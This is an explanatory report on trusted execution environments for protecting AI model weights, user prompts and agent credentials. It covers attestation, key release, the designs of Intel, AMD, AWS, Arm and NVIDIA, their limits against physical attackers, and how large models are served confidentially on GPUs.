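# Trusted Execution Environments for AI Models and Agents: Isolation, Attestation, Attacks and the Use of Several Vendors

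## What is a trusted execution environment, and what would it protect in an AI system?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a computer that is meant to keep its code and data out of reach of the machine's operator. It can also prove to a remote party which software it started with. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA each offer a version, and the large cloud companies rent out servers that have one. The use of TEEs is called confidential computing. An enclave is one running instance of a TEE. Depending on the design, it holds either a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

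TEEs address a gap in ordinary encryption. Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor working at normal speed needs the actual numbers, so a program's data sits unencrypted in memory while the program uses it. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe confidential computing as the way to close this gap. Cryptographic methods can also close it, such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout. But Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees broad agreement among researchers that TEEs are more practical for running AI models privately.

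A program on a rented server depends on several layers of other software. Firmware starts up the memory and devices, a bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and a hypervisor divides the physical machine into virtual ones and manages the memory of each. The hypervisor can usually read that memory too, so an administrator who controls it, or an intruder who has taken it over, can copy a running AI model without breaking any encryption. In this report, "host" means the operator and all the software it controls outside the enclave.

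### The assets and the parties

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode nearly everything it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them above all else. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a stolen copy would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are two years old, but the large gap between them is what matters, because the thief avoids the cost of training. The thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the owner had in place.

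Users' data needs protection as well. A 2025 whitepaper on confidential inference (inference is running a trained model) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the security firm Pattern Labs lists two things to protect: the user's inputs and outputs, and the model's weights and architecture. A less obvious asset is the cache of intermediate results that the server keeps while a language model writes an answer. The server computes these results from the conversation so far and stores them to avoid computing them again for every new word. Anyone who can read the cache may be able to reconstruct the conversation.

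Agents, programs that use a model to take actions through other software, add credentials and memory to what needs protecting. An agent that handles someone's email holds a password or an access key for the mailbox, and it may keep notes from one session to the next. A stolen access key lets the thief act as the user, which is a different kind of harm from reading what the user wrote. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide for organisations that build AI systems, includes a separate control for encrypting such keys and keeping them in a dedicated secrets manager.

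What needs protecting, and from whom, depends on the deployment. A model owner who rents servers does not want the cloud operator to see the weights or the user to recover them. A user may not want the owner or the operator to see the prompts. The infrastructure provider, in turn, cannot assume that its tenants' workloads are free of malicious code, as NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* points out. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party is relied on to do and what must never reach it. For example, the others rely on the platform operator to keep the service available and launch the enclave correctly, but it must never see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

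An outside auditor can check what code is running without seeing anyone's data. Gloria Z suggests that a treaty inspector could request the same proof from an AI company's servers that a user's software requests, and then review the code that the proof identifies. The hardware vendor doesn't need access to the weights or the prompts, but every other party depends on it to have built the chip properly, and almost none of them can check that it did.

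### Five hardware features

The first is memory isolation. The processor blocks all software outside the enclave from reading or writing the enclave's memory, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which on an ordinary machine have more privileges than any program. Arm's TrustZone does this by splitting memory into two "worlds" and keeping one closed to software running in the other.

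Isolation inside the processor gives limited protection once data leaves it, and most of a computer's memory is on separate chips. Many designs therefore encrypt memory. The processor encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back in, using a key that the hardware generates and holds in registers no software can read. The hypervisor continues to allocate memory and connect devices, but it handles ciphertext. It can still see which addresses the enclave uses and when, and that pattern sometimes reveals a lot.

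Neither feature tells anyone what is running in the enclave, which is the job of measurement. At launch the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software and settings it loads, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if a single bit of the input changes. Where several pieces of software load in turn, a common scheme folds each one into a running value:

$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \parallel H(c_i))$$

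Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software, $H$ is the hash function, $\parallel$ joins two strings, and $M_0$ is a fixed starting value. Because each value depends on the one before, nobody can drop, swap or reorder a piece without changing the final result. The measurement describes the enclave as it started and does not cover what happens afterwards.

A measurement alone is easy to fake, because a dishonest host could send the hash of the approved software and run something else. To prevent this, the manufacturer fuses a secret key, unique to each chip, into the silicon. That secret anchors an attestation key, which signs reports and comes with a chain of certificates leading back to the vendor. Without the chain, as Gloria Z puts it, a remote party would know only that some key had signed the hash.

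In attestation, the chip produces a report containing the measurement and the chip's firmware versions, and signs it with the attestation key. A remote verifier (the user, the model owner or a service acting for them) checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the contents with reference values, the measurements and versions it already knows to be good. The request normally includes a fresh random number, which the report must repeat, so that the host cannot send an old report. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, uses an example to explain why the evidence has to come from the chip. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, imagines asking a man in the audience to run a program inside a TEE because he might otherwise meddle with it. The man says he has done so, but his word can't be relied on, because the TEE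 was needed only because he wasn't trusted.

The word "attestation" is used more loosely in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signed hardware report identifies software and a platform but does not establish any of those properties, which have to be evaluated separately.

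The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a confidential virtual machine, that means the processor, its firmware, the vendor's handling of its keys, and everything running inside the enclave, including a complete operating system. The hypervisor, the cloud's administrators and the other tenants no longer have to be trusted, which is a real gain, but what remains is harder to inspect. Gloria Z considers the vendor's keys the hardest part to accept, because anyone who can certify an attestation key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without a chip.

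### Releasing a key to a rented server

Bartock and colleagues built a small demonstration of the parts working together, in which a machine-learning model runs on sample health data in a confidential virtual machine, on an Intel processor in Microsoft's cloud. First, the model's owner encrypts the model, puts the decryption key in a key management system, and records the reference values an enclave must match to receive the key. The encrypted model can then be stored on the rented server, where the host can't use it without the key.

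1. The program inside the enclave generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The program asks the processor for an attestation report and has the public key included in it.
3. An online verifier, in this case Intel's own, checks the report and returns a token with the results.
4. The program sends the token to a key broker that works for the model's owner. The broker compares the token with the reference values, and the key management system then applies a separate policy of its own.
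5. If both are satisfied, the broker encrypts the model's key in such a way that only the enclave's private key can open it. The program recovers the key, decrypts the model and begins work.

The second step puts the public key inside the signed report so that the host can't substitute its own. If the public key travelled separately, the host could take a genuine report from an honest enclave, attach its own public key, and receive the model's key. With the public key inside the report, the host can relay every message between the two sides but can't open any of them. If the host altered the enclave's startup software to copy the weights elsewhere, the measurement would change and the broker would withhold the model's key.

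A system should load weights and accept user data only after someone has approved the attestation report. Otherwise, Gloria Z warns, secrets sit in an unverified enclave until the approval. In a reply to a UK government consultation, the Confidential Computing Consortium describes the same sequence for protecting models from theft, with the owner's keys held in hardware security modules, devices built solely to guard keys.

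Bartock and colleagues claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation", and the cloud platform has to be patched and attested. In their demonstration, Intel makes the processor, runs the verifier and supplies the key broker. An owner who copied the setup exactly would no longer rely on Microsoft's administrators to keep the model secret, but would rely on Intel in all three roles.

### What RAND asks for

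*Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attackers in five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines a security level to match each. Confidential computing first appears at the fourth level, SL4, with the qualification "when available". SL4 addresses standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. These include many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, some of which can mount such operations more than 100 times a year. The benchmark for the level below, which addresses criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, does not mention enclaves.

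RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the third level's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Confidential computing was one of only two points that drew overwhelming agreement, although in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. By June 2026, however, private AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp were already running on designs of this kind, according to Gloria Z. She still rated support on graphics processors (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) as less mature than on ordinary processors.

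An enclave is only one of many requirements for SL4. The level also requires hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights, stronger physical security at the site, and four independent layers of security. SL5 is meant to protect against top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet meet that benchmark, and it called for new hardware designed specifically to protect models in use. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

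RAND's later guide, *Baseline Security Controls*, lists a secure enclave for data during processing among the measures that any AI project should plan at the design stage, without specifying a class of attacker. The guide is probably compatible with the earlier document, though it seems to set a much lower standard, because an enclave is a sensible precaution for an ordinary company worried about a careless or compromised cloud account and also one of several layers needed against an intelligence agency. The guide's companion page is harder to defend when it repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custodian, that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Gloria Z takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that designers had mainly software attacks in mind and that a state with physical access to the server could extract keys through the memory wiring comparatively easily.

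### What an enclave leaves open

A TEE does not check whether the code it runs is safe. If a program has a flaw that lets an attacker in, or simply sends its data to another server, secrets can leak even though the hardware is working correctly. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal agent in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is exactly the software they chose. The agent relies on Anthropic's Claude for its reasoning and sends it prompts over the internet. Amazon cannot read those prompts in the enclave's memory, but Anthropic receives them because its service runs outside the enclave. This happens without any bug, and the user may have expected the enclave to protect more than it does.

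An enclave also cannot stop attackers from using a model's answers to copy it. An attacker with an ordinary account can send many queries and use the replies to reconstruct some of the weights (model extraction) or to train an imitation (distillation). RAND lists both as separate attacks, and most of its experts agreed that their feasibility is uncertain. Defences against these attacks, such as a cap on queries per account, belong elsewhere in the system.

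The host still controls availability, because it supplies the power, processor time and network connection and can withdraw any of them. This is why, in NVIDIA's table, the other parties rely on the platform operator to keep the service running. An interruption is tolerable for someone protecting model weights, since the weights stay secret when the model stops, but it is worse for an agent that loses its server halfway through a transaction.

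An enclave does not protect anything kept outside it. RAND observes that thieves can take a model from a less secure copy however well the main one is defended, and its list of attacks includes bribery and extortion of staff. Some of a laboratory's most valuable property cannot be put in an enclave at all. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A person can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation.

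## How do the enclave designs on the market differ?

The commercial designs assume much the same attacker. In *SoK* (2024), a survey of server TEEs, Li, Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who controls all the software outside the enclave. This attacker can run any privileged instruction, can start, pause or destroy enclaves, and still allocates memory, devices and processor time. The designs differ in how they let an untrusted host manage the machine and in what protection they offer against someone with physical access to the hardware.

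Enclave designs differ partly in how they protect page tables. Software uses virtual addresses, and page tables tell the processor which physical page, usually four kilobytes of memory, each address refers to. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the tables that assign physical pages to each virtual machine. A malicious hypervisor could swap two of an enclave's pages, or give one page to two enclaves, without reading their contents. A design therefore has to take the tables away from the hypervisor or check what it writes in them.

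The designs also differ in how well the hardware protects memory outside the processor. Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot read the data. Integrity means that the processor detects altered data, and freshness means that it detects when someone has put back an older version. Freshness is the hardest to provide because the old version is genuine data that the enclave wrote at the same address under the same key. Suppose an enclave allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count in memory. An attacker who can restore the old count after every guess can keep guessing indefinitely, even without being able to read or forge anything.

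### Intel SGX and the cost of freshness

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), released in 2015, isolate part of a program. The operating system keeps control of the page tables, but the processor checks each access to enclave memory against its own record of which enclave owns the page. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that these checks, not encryption, separate enclaves from each other, because all enclaves on a machine share one memory key.

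The original SGX gave all three memory guarantees, including freshness. Each block of protected memory had a counter that went up with every write, and the processor stored a tag beside the block:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a \parallel n \parallel C)$$

Here $C$ is the encrypted block, $a$ its address and $n$ its counter. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the key $K$ can compute. If an attacker restored an old block with its old tag, the check would fail because the counter had since increased. But the counters were also in ordinary memory, so the attacker could restore the old counter too. To prevent this, the hardware used an integrity tree, in which another counter one level up protected each group of counters, and so on up to a top level that never left the processor.

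The tree limits how much memory the processor can protect. With $R$ counters on the chip and $L$ levels below them, the protected memory $S$ grows as

$$S \propto R \times 8^{L}$$

Adding storage on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion, while adding a level to the integrity tree multiplies it by eight. But each level takes up memory and may require another fetch every time the processor reads a block. Johnson and colleagues considered caching and other ways to reduce this overhead, and decided to drop the tree from the server version of SGX, usually called Scalable SGX.

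According to Intel, the limit on enclave memory rose from 256 MB on earlier Xeon server platforms to 512 GB per processor. With the same on-chip storage, the old scheme would have needed four more levels to cover this 2,048-fold increase. The increase matters for AI because a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and 256 MB would hold less than 0.2 per cent of it.

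Scalable SGX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a standard method that works on 16-byte blocks:

$$C = E_{K_1}(P \oplus T) \oplus T$$

Here $P$ is the original data, $E_{K_1}$ is encryption under the memory key, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, and $T$ is a value that the processor derives from the address with another key. Because nothing in the formula changes with time, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly later.

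Johnson and colleagues explain that software attackers still cannot read, alter or replay enclave memory. Against a physical attacker, the design no longer protects integrity or freshness, and it protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and cannot watch it change. A memory module pulled from a dead server therefore reveals little, but an attacker who records memory traffic for hours can work out which values recur.

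Removing the tree also made new checks against software attacks necessary. On a complicated server, two addresses can point to the same physical location, which engineers call aliasing, and a host could use an ordinary address to reach enclave memory. The tree would have detected the resulting changes. Scalable SGX instead uses a spare bit in the error-correcting memory to mark every 64-byte line (the unit in which processors move data) that an enclave wrote. Ordinary software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the processor treats it as an attack and disables SGX. The bit cannot reveal two aliases that both lie inside the protected region, so trusted firmware searches for those at startup.

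Intel did keep replay protection for the link between processors in two-processor servers. Enclave data crosses this exposed link, and the link's encryption provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness. A link is probably much easier to protect from replay than memory, because its two ends only have to agree on their place in a stream of messages, while memory needs a counter for every block.

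For attestation, an Intel enclave called the quoting enclave creates the attestation key and signs reports with it. Another Intel enclave certifies that key with a second key, derived from a secret in the processor's fuses. Intel keeps a copy of this secret so it can derive the second key itself and issue a certificate for it. A server with several processors generates a new shared secret during its first setup and sends a copy to a registration service. In both cases, a copy of the secret behind the chip's identity exists outside the chip, so Gloria Z's worry about vendors' keys has some basis.

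### Intel TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move existing software into an enclave without splitting it up. The enclave then contains an operating system, which makes its trusted computing base larger than that of an SGX enclave. Li and colleagues advise against ranking the security of designs by the size of the trusted computing base, partly because most commercial designs are closed and partly because developers are now writing much smaller operating systems for enclaves.

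The central component of Intel TDX is the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs and that runs in its own processor mode. Intel's white paper on TDX describes the module as standing between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still chooses which physical pages a virtual machine gets, but it has to call the module to enter them in the page tables. The module encrypts these tables under the virtual machine's own key. It also keeps a record of every page, so that no private page can belong to two virtual machines or appear at two addresses in one. Whenever the virtual machine stops running, the module saves the contents of the processor's registers and clears the registers before the hypervisor takes over.

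A virtual machine also has to exchange data with disks and networks. One bit in each address shows whether a page is private or shared, and the hypervisor manages a separate set of tables for shared pages. The processor does not run code from shared pages, so the host cannot inject instructions that way.

The processor generates a separate AES-XTS key for each virtual machine and marks every private line of memory with an ownership bit. If the hypervisor tries to read a private line, it gets a fixed pattern and never sees the ciphertext. Intel calls this arrangement logical integrity. A stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit tag to each line. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, lists what goes into it:

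$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(C \parallel T \parallel m)$$

$C$ is the ciphertext, $T$ again depends on the address, and $m$ is the line's status bits, including the ownership bit. The check fails if someone has altered the line, moved it from another address or copied it from another virtual machine. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts, and each failure shuts the virtual machine down. Unlike the formula for the original SGX, this one contains no counter, so an old line passes the check if someone restores it with its old tag.

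According to the same paper, software cannot read, alter or replay private memory in either mode. Against a physical attacker, both modes provide only "partial" confidentiality, for the same reason as in Scalable SGX, and neither provides freshness. Only the cryptographic mode protects integrity against such an attacker, and that protection is also partial.

Intel's white paper claims more protection, saying that TDX strengthens the defence against some active attacks on the memory interface, such as modifying, relocating and aliasing data, though not against replay. The same sentence appears in the earlier edition, which describes only cryptographic integrity, and Intel seems to have left it unchanged when it added the weaker mode. The 2026 paper is the better guide because it treats the modes separately.

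It is hard to find out which mode a typical server uses, because the sources conflict. The white paper calls cryptographic integrity the default, while *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) says the default is logical integrity. Intel's *Hardware Setup* guide allows either setting and notes that cryptographic integrity needs memory modules of a particular specification. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions for enabling TDX tell administrators to disable "Global Memory Integrity", which appears to be cryptographic integrity.

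An operator also has a practical reason to leave the stronger integrity mode off. Its tags take up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so Intel presents the mode as a trade-off against reliability. A customer should probably assume logical integrity unless the platform's certificates, which record the mode, show otherwise. A verifier can require the stronger mode.

TDX relies on SGX for its attestation. The TDX module collects the virtual machine's measurements, and the processor puts them in a report that can only be checked on the same physical machine. An SGX quoting enclave then checks the report and signs a version that other machines can verify, with certificates leading back to Intel. TDX customers therefore depend on this enclave and SGX's memory protection to keep the attestation key safe, even if they don't use SGX directly.

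### AMD SEV-SNP and Hygon CSV

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) also protects whole virtual machines, but it lets the hypervisor manage the page tables and has the processor check them against a Reverse Map Table. The page tables map addresses in a virtual machine to physical pages, while the Reverse Map Table records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at which address. If the two disagree, the processor blocks the access.

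The hypervisor still has to move memory, so it can request changes to the Reverse Map Table. Each change clears a flag that shows the virtual machine has accepted the page. The virtual machine must accept the page again before using it, so moving a page without its agreement causes an error it can detect. Intel's module prevents a bad mapping from entering the tables, while AMD's hardware lets the hypervisor write one and then blocks its use. The practical result should be similar for a non-malicious workload.

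The processor itself, a separate security processor or a privileged enclave may sign attestation reports (Li et al.). Intel uses an enclave, and AMD uses a small security processor on the same chip, which also launches virtual machines and manages their keys. AMD's signing key depends on a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so a chip running old firmware cannot sign as if it were up to date.

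SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key but does not attach a tag to each line. Its integrity protection comes from the Reverse Map Table, which restricts software but not someone tampering directly with the memory modules. In this respect it resembles TDX with logical integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues group SEV-SNP with TDX and Scalable SGX as designs that keep memory confidential without ensuring freshness, and link the omission to the need to handle large cloud workloads.

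The Chinese company Hygon sells a comparable technology called China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Hygon based its server processors on a design it licensed from AMD. CSV was originally related to AMD's encrypted virtualization, but used Chinese cryptographic standards and Hygon's own keys.

### AWS Nitro Enclaves

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Nitro Enclaves on its own hypervisor and server hardware. A customer can set aside some of a rented virtual machine's processor cores and memory for an enclave. The enclave has no permanent storage and no network connection, only a local channel to that virtual machine. Even the customer's administrators cannot log in to it. AWS's hypervisor manages the page tables, and AWS signs the attestation through its own certificate chain.

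Experts disagree on whether Nitro belongs in the same category as SGX and SEV-SNP. Li and colleagues leave it out of their survey because they consider it a TEE implemented entirely in software. In *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, Connell, Fang and colleagues, who built a key recovery service for the messaging app Signal, count it as a hardware enclave alongside Intel's and AMD's.

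Both positions are defensible, but they matter for different threats. Nitro isolates an enclave from other customers and from careless or malicious people on the customer's own side. It offers less than the other designs to a customer whose main worry is AWS, because AWS runs the machine, writes the hypervisor and signs the attestation. AWS says its operators cannot read customers' memory, but customers have to take that on trust. With TDX or SEV-SNP on the same cloud, the isolation and attestation would at least come from a separate company, the chip vendor.

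### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) extends TrustZone from two worlds to four. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes it as a way to remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. The normal world runs ordinary software and the hypervisor, and the secure world is kept from TrustZone. The realm world runs confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, and the root world runs a small amount of firmware that controls the boundaries. The hardware checks every access against a table that assigns each physical page to one of the four worlds.

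CCA handles page tables much as TDX does. The hypervisor supplies memory and calls trusted software, the Realm Management Monitor, to map it into a realm. CCA also gives a remote user a standard measurement of what is running. TrustZone lacks this, which led Li and colleagues to exclude it from their survey.

Arm licenses its architecture to other companies, which decide much of what a buyer gets. The architecture calls for encryption of realm memory but allows stronger or weaker protection against tampering and replay. Each chip has its own attestation key, with certificates that come through the chip's maker. A verifier therefore learns less from knowing that a workload runs on Arm CCA than from knowing that it runs on SEV-SNP, and also has to know which company built the processor and how.

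### NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing

None of the processor designs above protects data once it is in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's H100 adds this protection through what Forough and colleagues call Compute Protected Regions. The GPU blocks the host from this part of its memory and encrypts data on the way to and from a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine and manages the GPU's page tables, so the GPU cannot provide a complete enclave without TDX, SEV-SNP or a similar design.

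The H100 does not encrypt its main memory. The memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the processor, with no exposed module or socket to tap, and NVIDIA treats the inside of the package as trusted. A server's ordinary memory modules, by contrast, can be removed by hand. The GPU signs its attestation with a key that is unique to the chip and certified by NVIDIA, so a verifier has two reports to check, one from NVIDIA's GPU and one from the CPU maker's processor.

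The H100's main weakness was the connection between components. Data had to pass through an encrypted staging area in shared memory, and traffic between GPUs lacked comparable protection. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption to NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. It also added support for direct encrypted transfers to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of processors and GPUs. These changes matter most for models too large for a single GPU.

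### What the vendors exclude

Li and colleagues note that commercial designs exclude denial of service from their threat models because the host can always switch the machine off. Most also exclude side channels, which reveal data through timing or patterns of memory access. Intel advises programmers to avoid code whose memory accesses depend on a secret.

Excluding physical attacks is more awkward, because confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the company that owns the building. The vendors do claim some protection. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, says TDX should resist simple physical attacks such as probing memory or swapping modules. But Intel says its AES-XTS encryption does not protect against interposers, which are devices that sit between the processor and a memory module and observe or alter the traffic. AMD also excludes interposer attacks on SEV-SNP.

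Intel recommends that anyone relying on an enclave should find out who has physical control of the machine. A platform owner can show which platform certificates belong to its servers, so that a verifier can reject a genuine Intel processor in an unknown location. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the trust in the operator that enclaves were meant to remove.

Applications can partly make up for the lack of replay protection. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker with physical access can restore old pages, so they keep copies of the data on several machines. They also changed how those machines agree on the current state, so that each group tolerates up to two rolled-back machines. Hardware might eventually do better. *SecScale* (2024), a research proposal, claims to combine large enclaves with replay protection with only a modest slowdown. It lets the processor use data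 before the check has finished and replaces the tall tree of counters with many smaller structures.

The loss matters little for a model's weights, which do not change once they are in memory, so an old copy is the same as the current one. It matters more for page tables, access keys, usage limits and an agent's notes, which do change, because a stale version of any of them could do real harm. The last two columns of the table concern an attacker with physical access to memory.

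| Design | What it isolates | Who manages the page tables | Who certifies the attestation key | Detects altered memory | Detects replayed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Part of a program | Operating system, with processor checks | Intel | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX | Part of a program | Operating system, with processor checks | Intel | No | No |
| TDX, logical integrity | Virtual machine | TDX module | Intel, through SGX | No | No |
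| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Virtual machine | TDX module | Intel, through SGX | Partly | No |
| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Hypervisor, with Reverse Map Table checks | AMD | No | No |
| Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine split off from the customer's own | AWS's hypervisor | AWS | Relies on AWS's control of the site | Relies on AWS's control of the site |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Realm Management Monitor | The chip's maker | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |
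| NVIDIA H100 | GPU and its memory | Driver inside the CPU enclave | NVIDIA | Relies on the sealed package | Relies on the sealed package |

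## How does a large model run inside enclaves, and how much slower is it?

To serve a large language model confidentially, an operator usually needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and one or more GPUs that extend its protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design in which the enclave's only connection to the outside is a tunnel to the host. Ordinary programs on the host fetch encrypted files and relay messages through this tunnel. The program inside the enclave is a loader that can decrypt and run many models. It has no built-in secrets, because anyone with a copy of the enclave's software could extract them.

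### From encrypted weights to an answer

The weights reach the server encrypted. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes packaging them as a container image, the standard format for shipping cloud software, so that existing tools can store and copy them. The encrypted files still need some protection, because a thief could keep a copy in case the key leaks or the encryption is later broken.

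The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures the software as it loads. The virtual machine must then check that its GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, since a dishonest host could attach an ordinary one. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this check on NVIDIA's Hopper generation. As in CPU attestation, the GPU receives a fresh random number and returns a signed report. It signs the report with a key that it derives while booting, and a permanent identity key in the chip certifies that key.

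The verifier uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report. NVIDIA thus publishes the reference values as well as making the chip and certifying its key.

Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the CPU and GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average. Their verifier ran on the same machine, and they skipped some checks because the Intel processor was a pre-production model and the verifier did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements. Attestation would probably take longer in a real deployment. But it happens when a server starts or a user connects, so it does not slow down each word of the answer.

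The virtual machine then gets the key to the model's weights from a key broker, much as in Bartock and colleagues' demonstration. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, however, the broker receives reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and an attestation service can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA and the CPU's to Intel. The model's owner can therefore refuse to release the key if the CPU enclave is genuine but the GPU is unprotected.

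The loader decrypts the weights inside the CPU enclave and moves them to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The host can observe this connection, so the CPU enclave and the GPU first agree on a session key. The driver encrypts the data with AES-GCM, which also detects tampering, and passes it through a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory.

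Users can now send prompts to the service, encrypted in one of two ways. With ordinary web encryption, the provider's own server decrypts each prompt and forwards it to the enclave. The enclave can still protect the weights, but the provider sees everything the user writes. With end-to-end encryption, the user's software checks the enclave's attestation report and encrypts the prompt with the public key in that report.

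The GPU then generates the answer one token at a time and sends each token back to the CPU enclave through the bounce buffer. The enclave encrypts the text for the user, and the host relays it but cannot read it. The host still sees the timing and volume of the traffic, and Gloria Z warns that these can sometimes identify a user.

### Where to keep the weight key

Weights are large files, so owners commonly use two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the other encrypts the first key and stays in a key management system. To load the model, the enclave sends the encrypted first key to this system, which decrypts it once the enclave has passed attestation.

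Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key management system. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, which often supports enclaves already. But anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights outside an enclave. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, so this option is unsuitable if the owner doesn't trust the provider.

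The owner could instead run the key service on its own machine. The cloud provider then has no control over the policy, but the owner has to build a secure service, connect it over an outside network and check attestation reports correctly. The third choice is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. It is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so an enclave that holds the key in memory has to stay on all the time. An owner could also split the key among several enclaves.

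Wherever the key is stored, the owner has to keep the list of approved enclaves up to date. If an engineer fixes a flaw in the loader but nobody removes the old version's measurement from the policy, an attacker who controls the host can start the old loader, which passes attestation and receives the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

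### Accelerators with and without their own protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator (a GPU or other AI chip) inside the protected boundary. In the first, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Ideally, only the accelerator could obtain the keys for the weights and prompts, and the CPU would need no enclave because it would only pass encrypted data along. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the accelerator itself, such as a way to re-enable its debugging features or load a second program beside the model.

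NVIDIA's current design uses two enclaves, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. The CPU enclave decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so weights and prompts exist unencrypted in both enclaves. A successful attack on either one can expose them. The GPU's protection is therefore only as useful as that of the CPU, whose memory is easier to reach.

The second approach is for accelerators that lack these features or do not use them. The system attaches the accelerator to the CPU enclave and tries to block other software from accessing it. For example, the hardware can allow only the processor cores assigned to the enclave to communicate with the accelerator. The system can also treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave and attach the accelerator to it, but this puts a complete operating system inside the enclave.

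Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this second approach "not airtight" because data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone who can observe that connection may be able to read the weights and prompts. The accelerator still has to isolate its memory and disable debugging, and a remote user has no signed evidence that it does so if it lacks its own attestation. The approach can keep out other software on the server, but it is a poor choice against an operator who might tamper with the hardware.

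### Models that span many GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, and some do not fit on one server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have up to a few trillion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters at one byte each would take up 2 terabytes, but eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory combined.

GPUs working on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results, which can reveal what users wrote, so each GPU must be attested and the links between them must be protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design. NVIDIA's older Hopper generation has a mode called Protected PCIe that lets a model use all eight GPUs in a server, but NVLink encryption came only with Blackwell.

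*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200 GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent and made small messages take about four times as long. Confidential mode also prevents the switch between GPUs from copying one message to several of them at once, so software that relies on this feature has to use another method.

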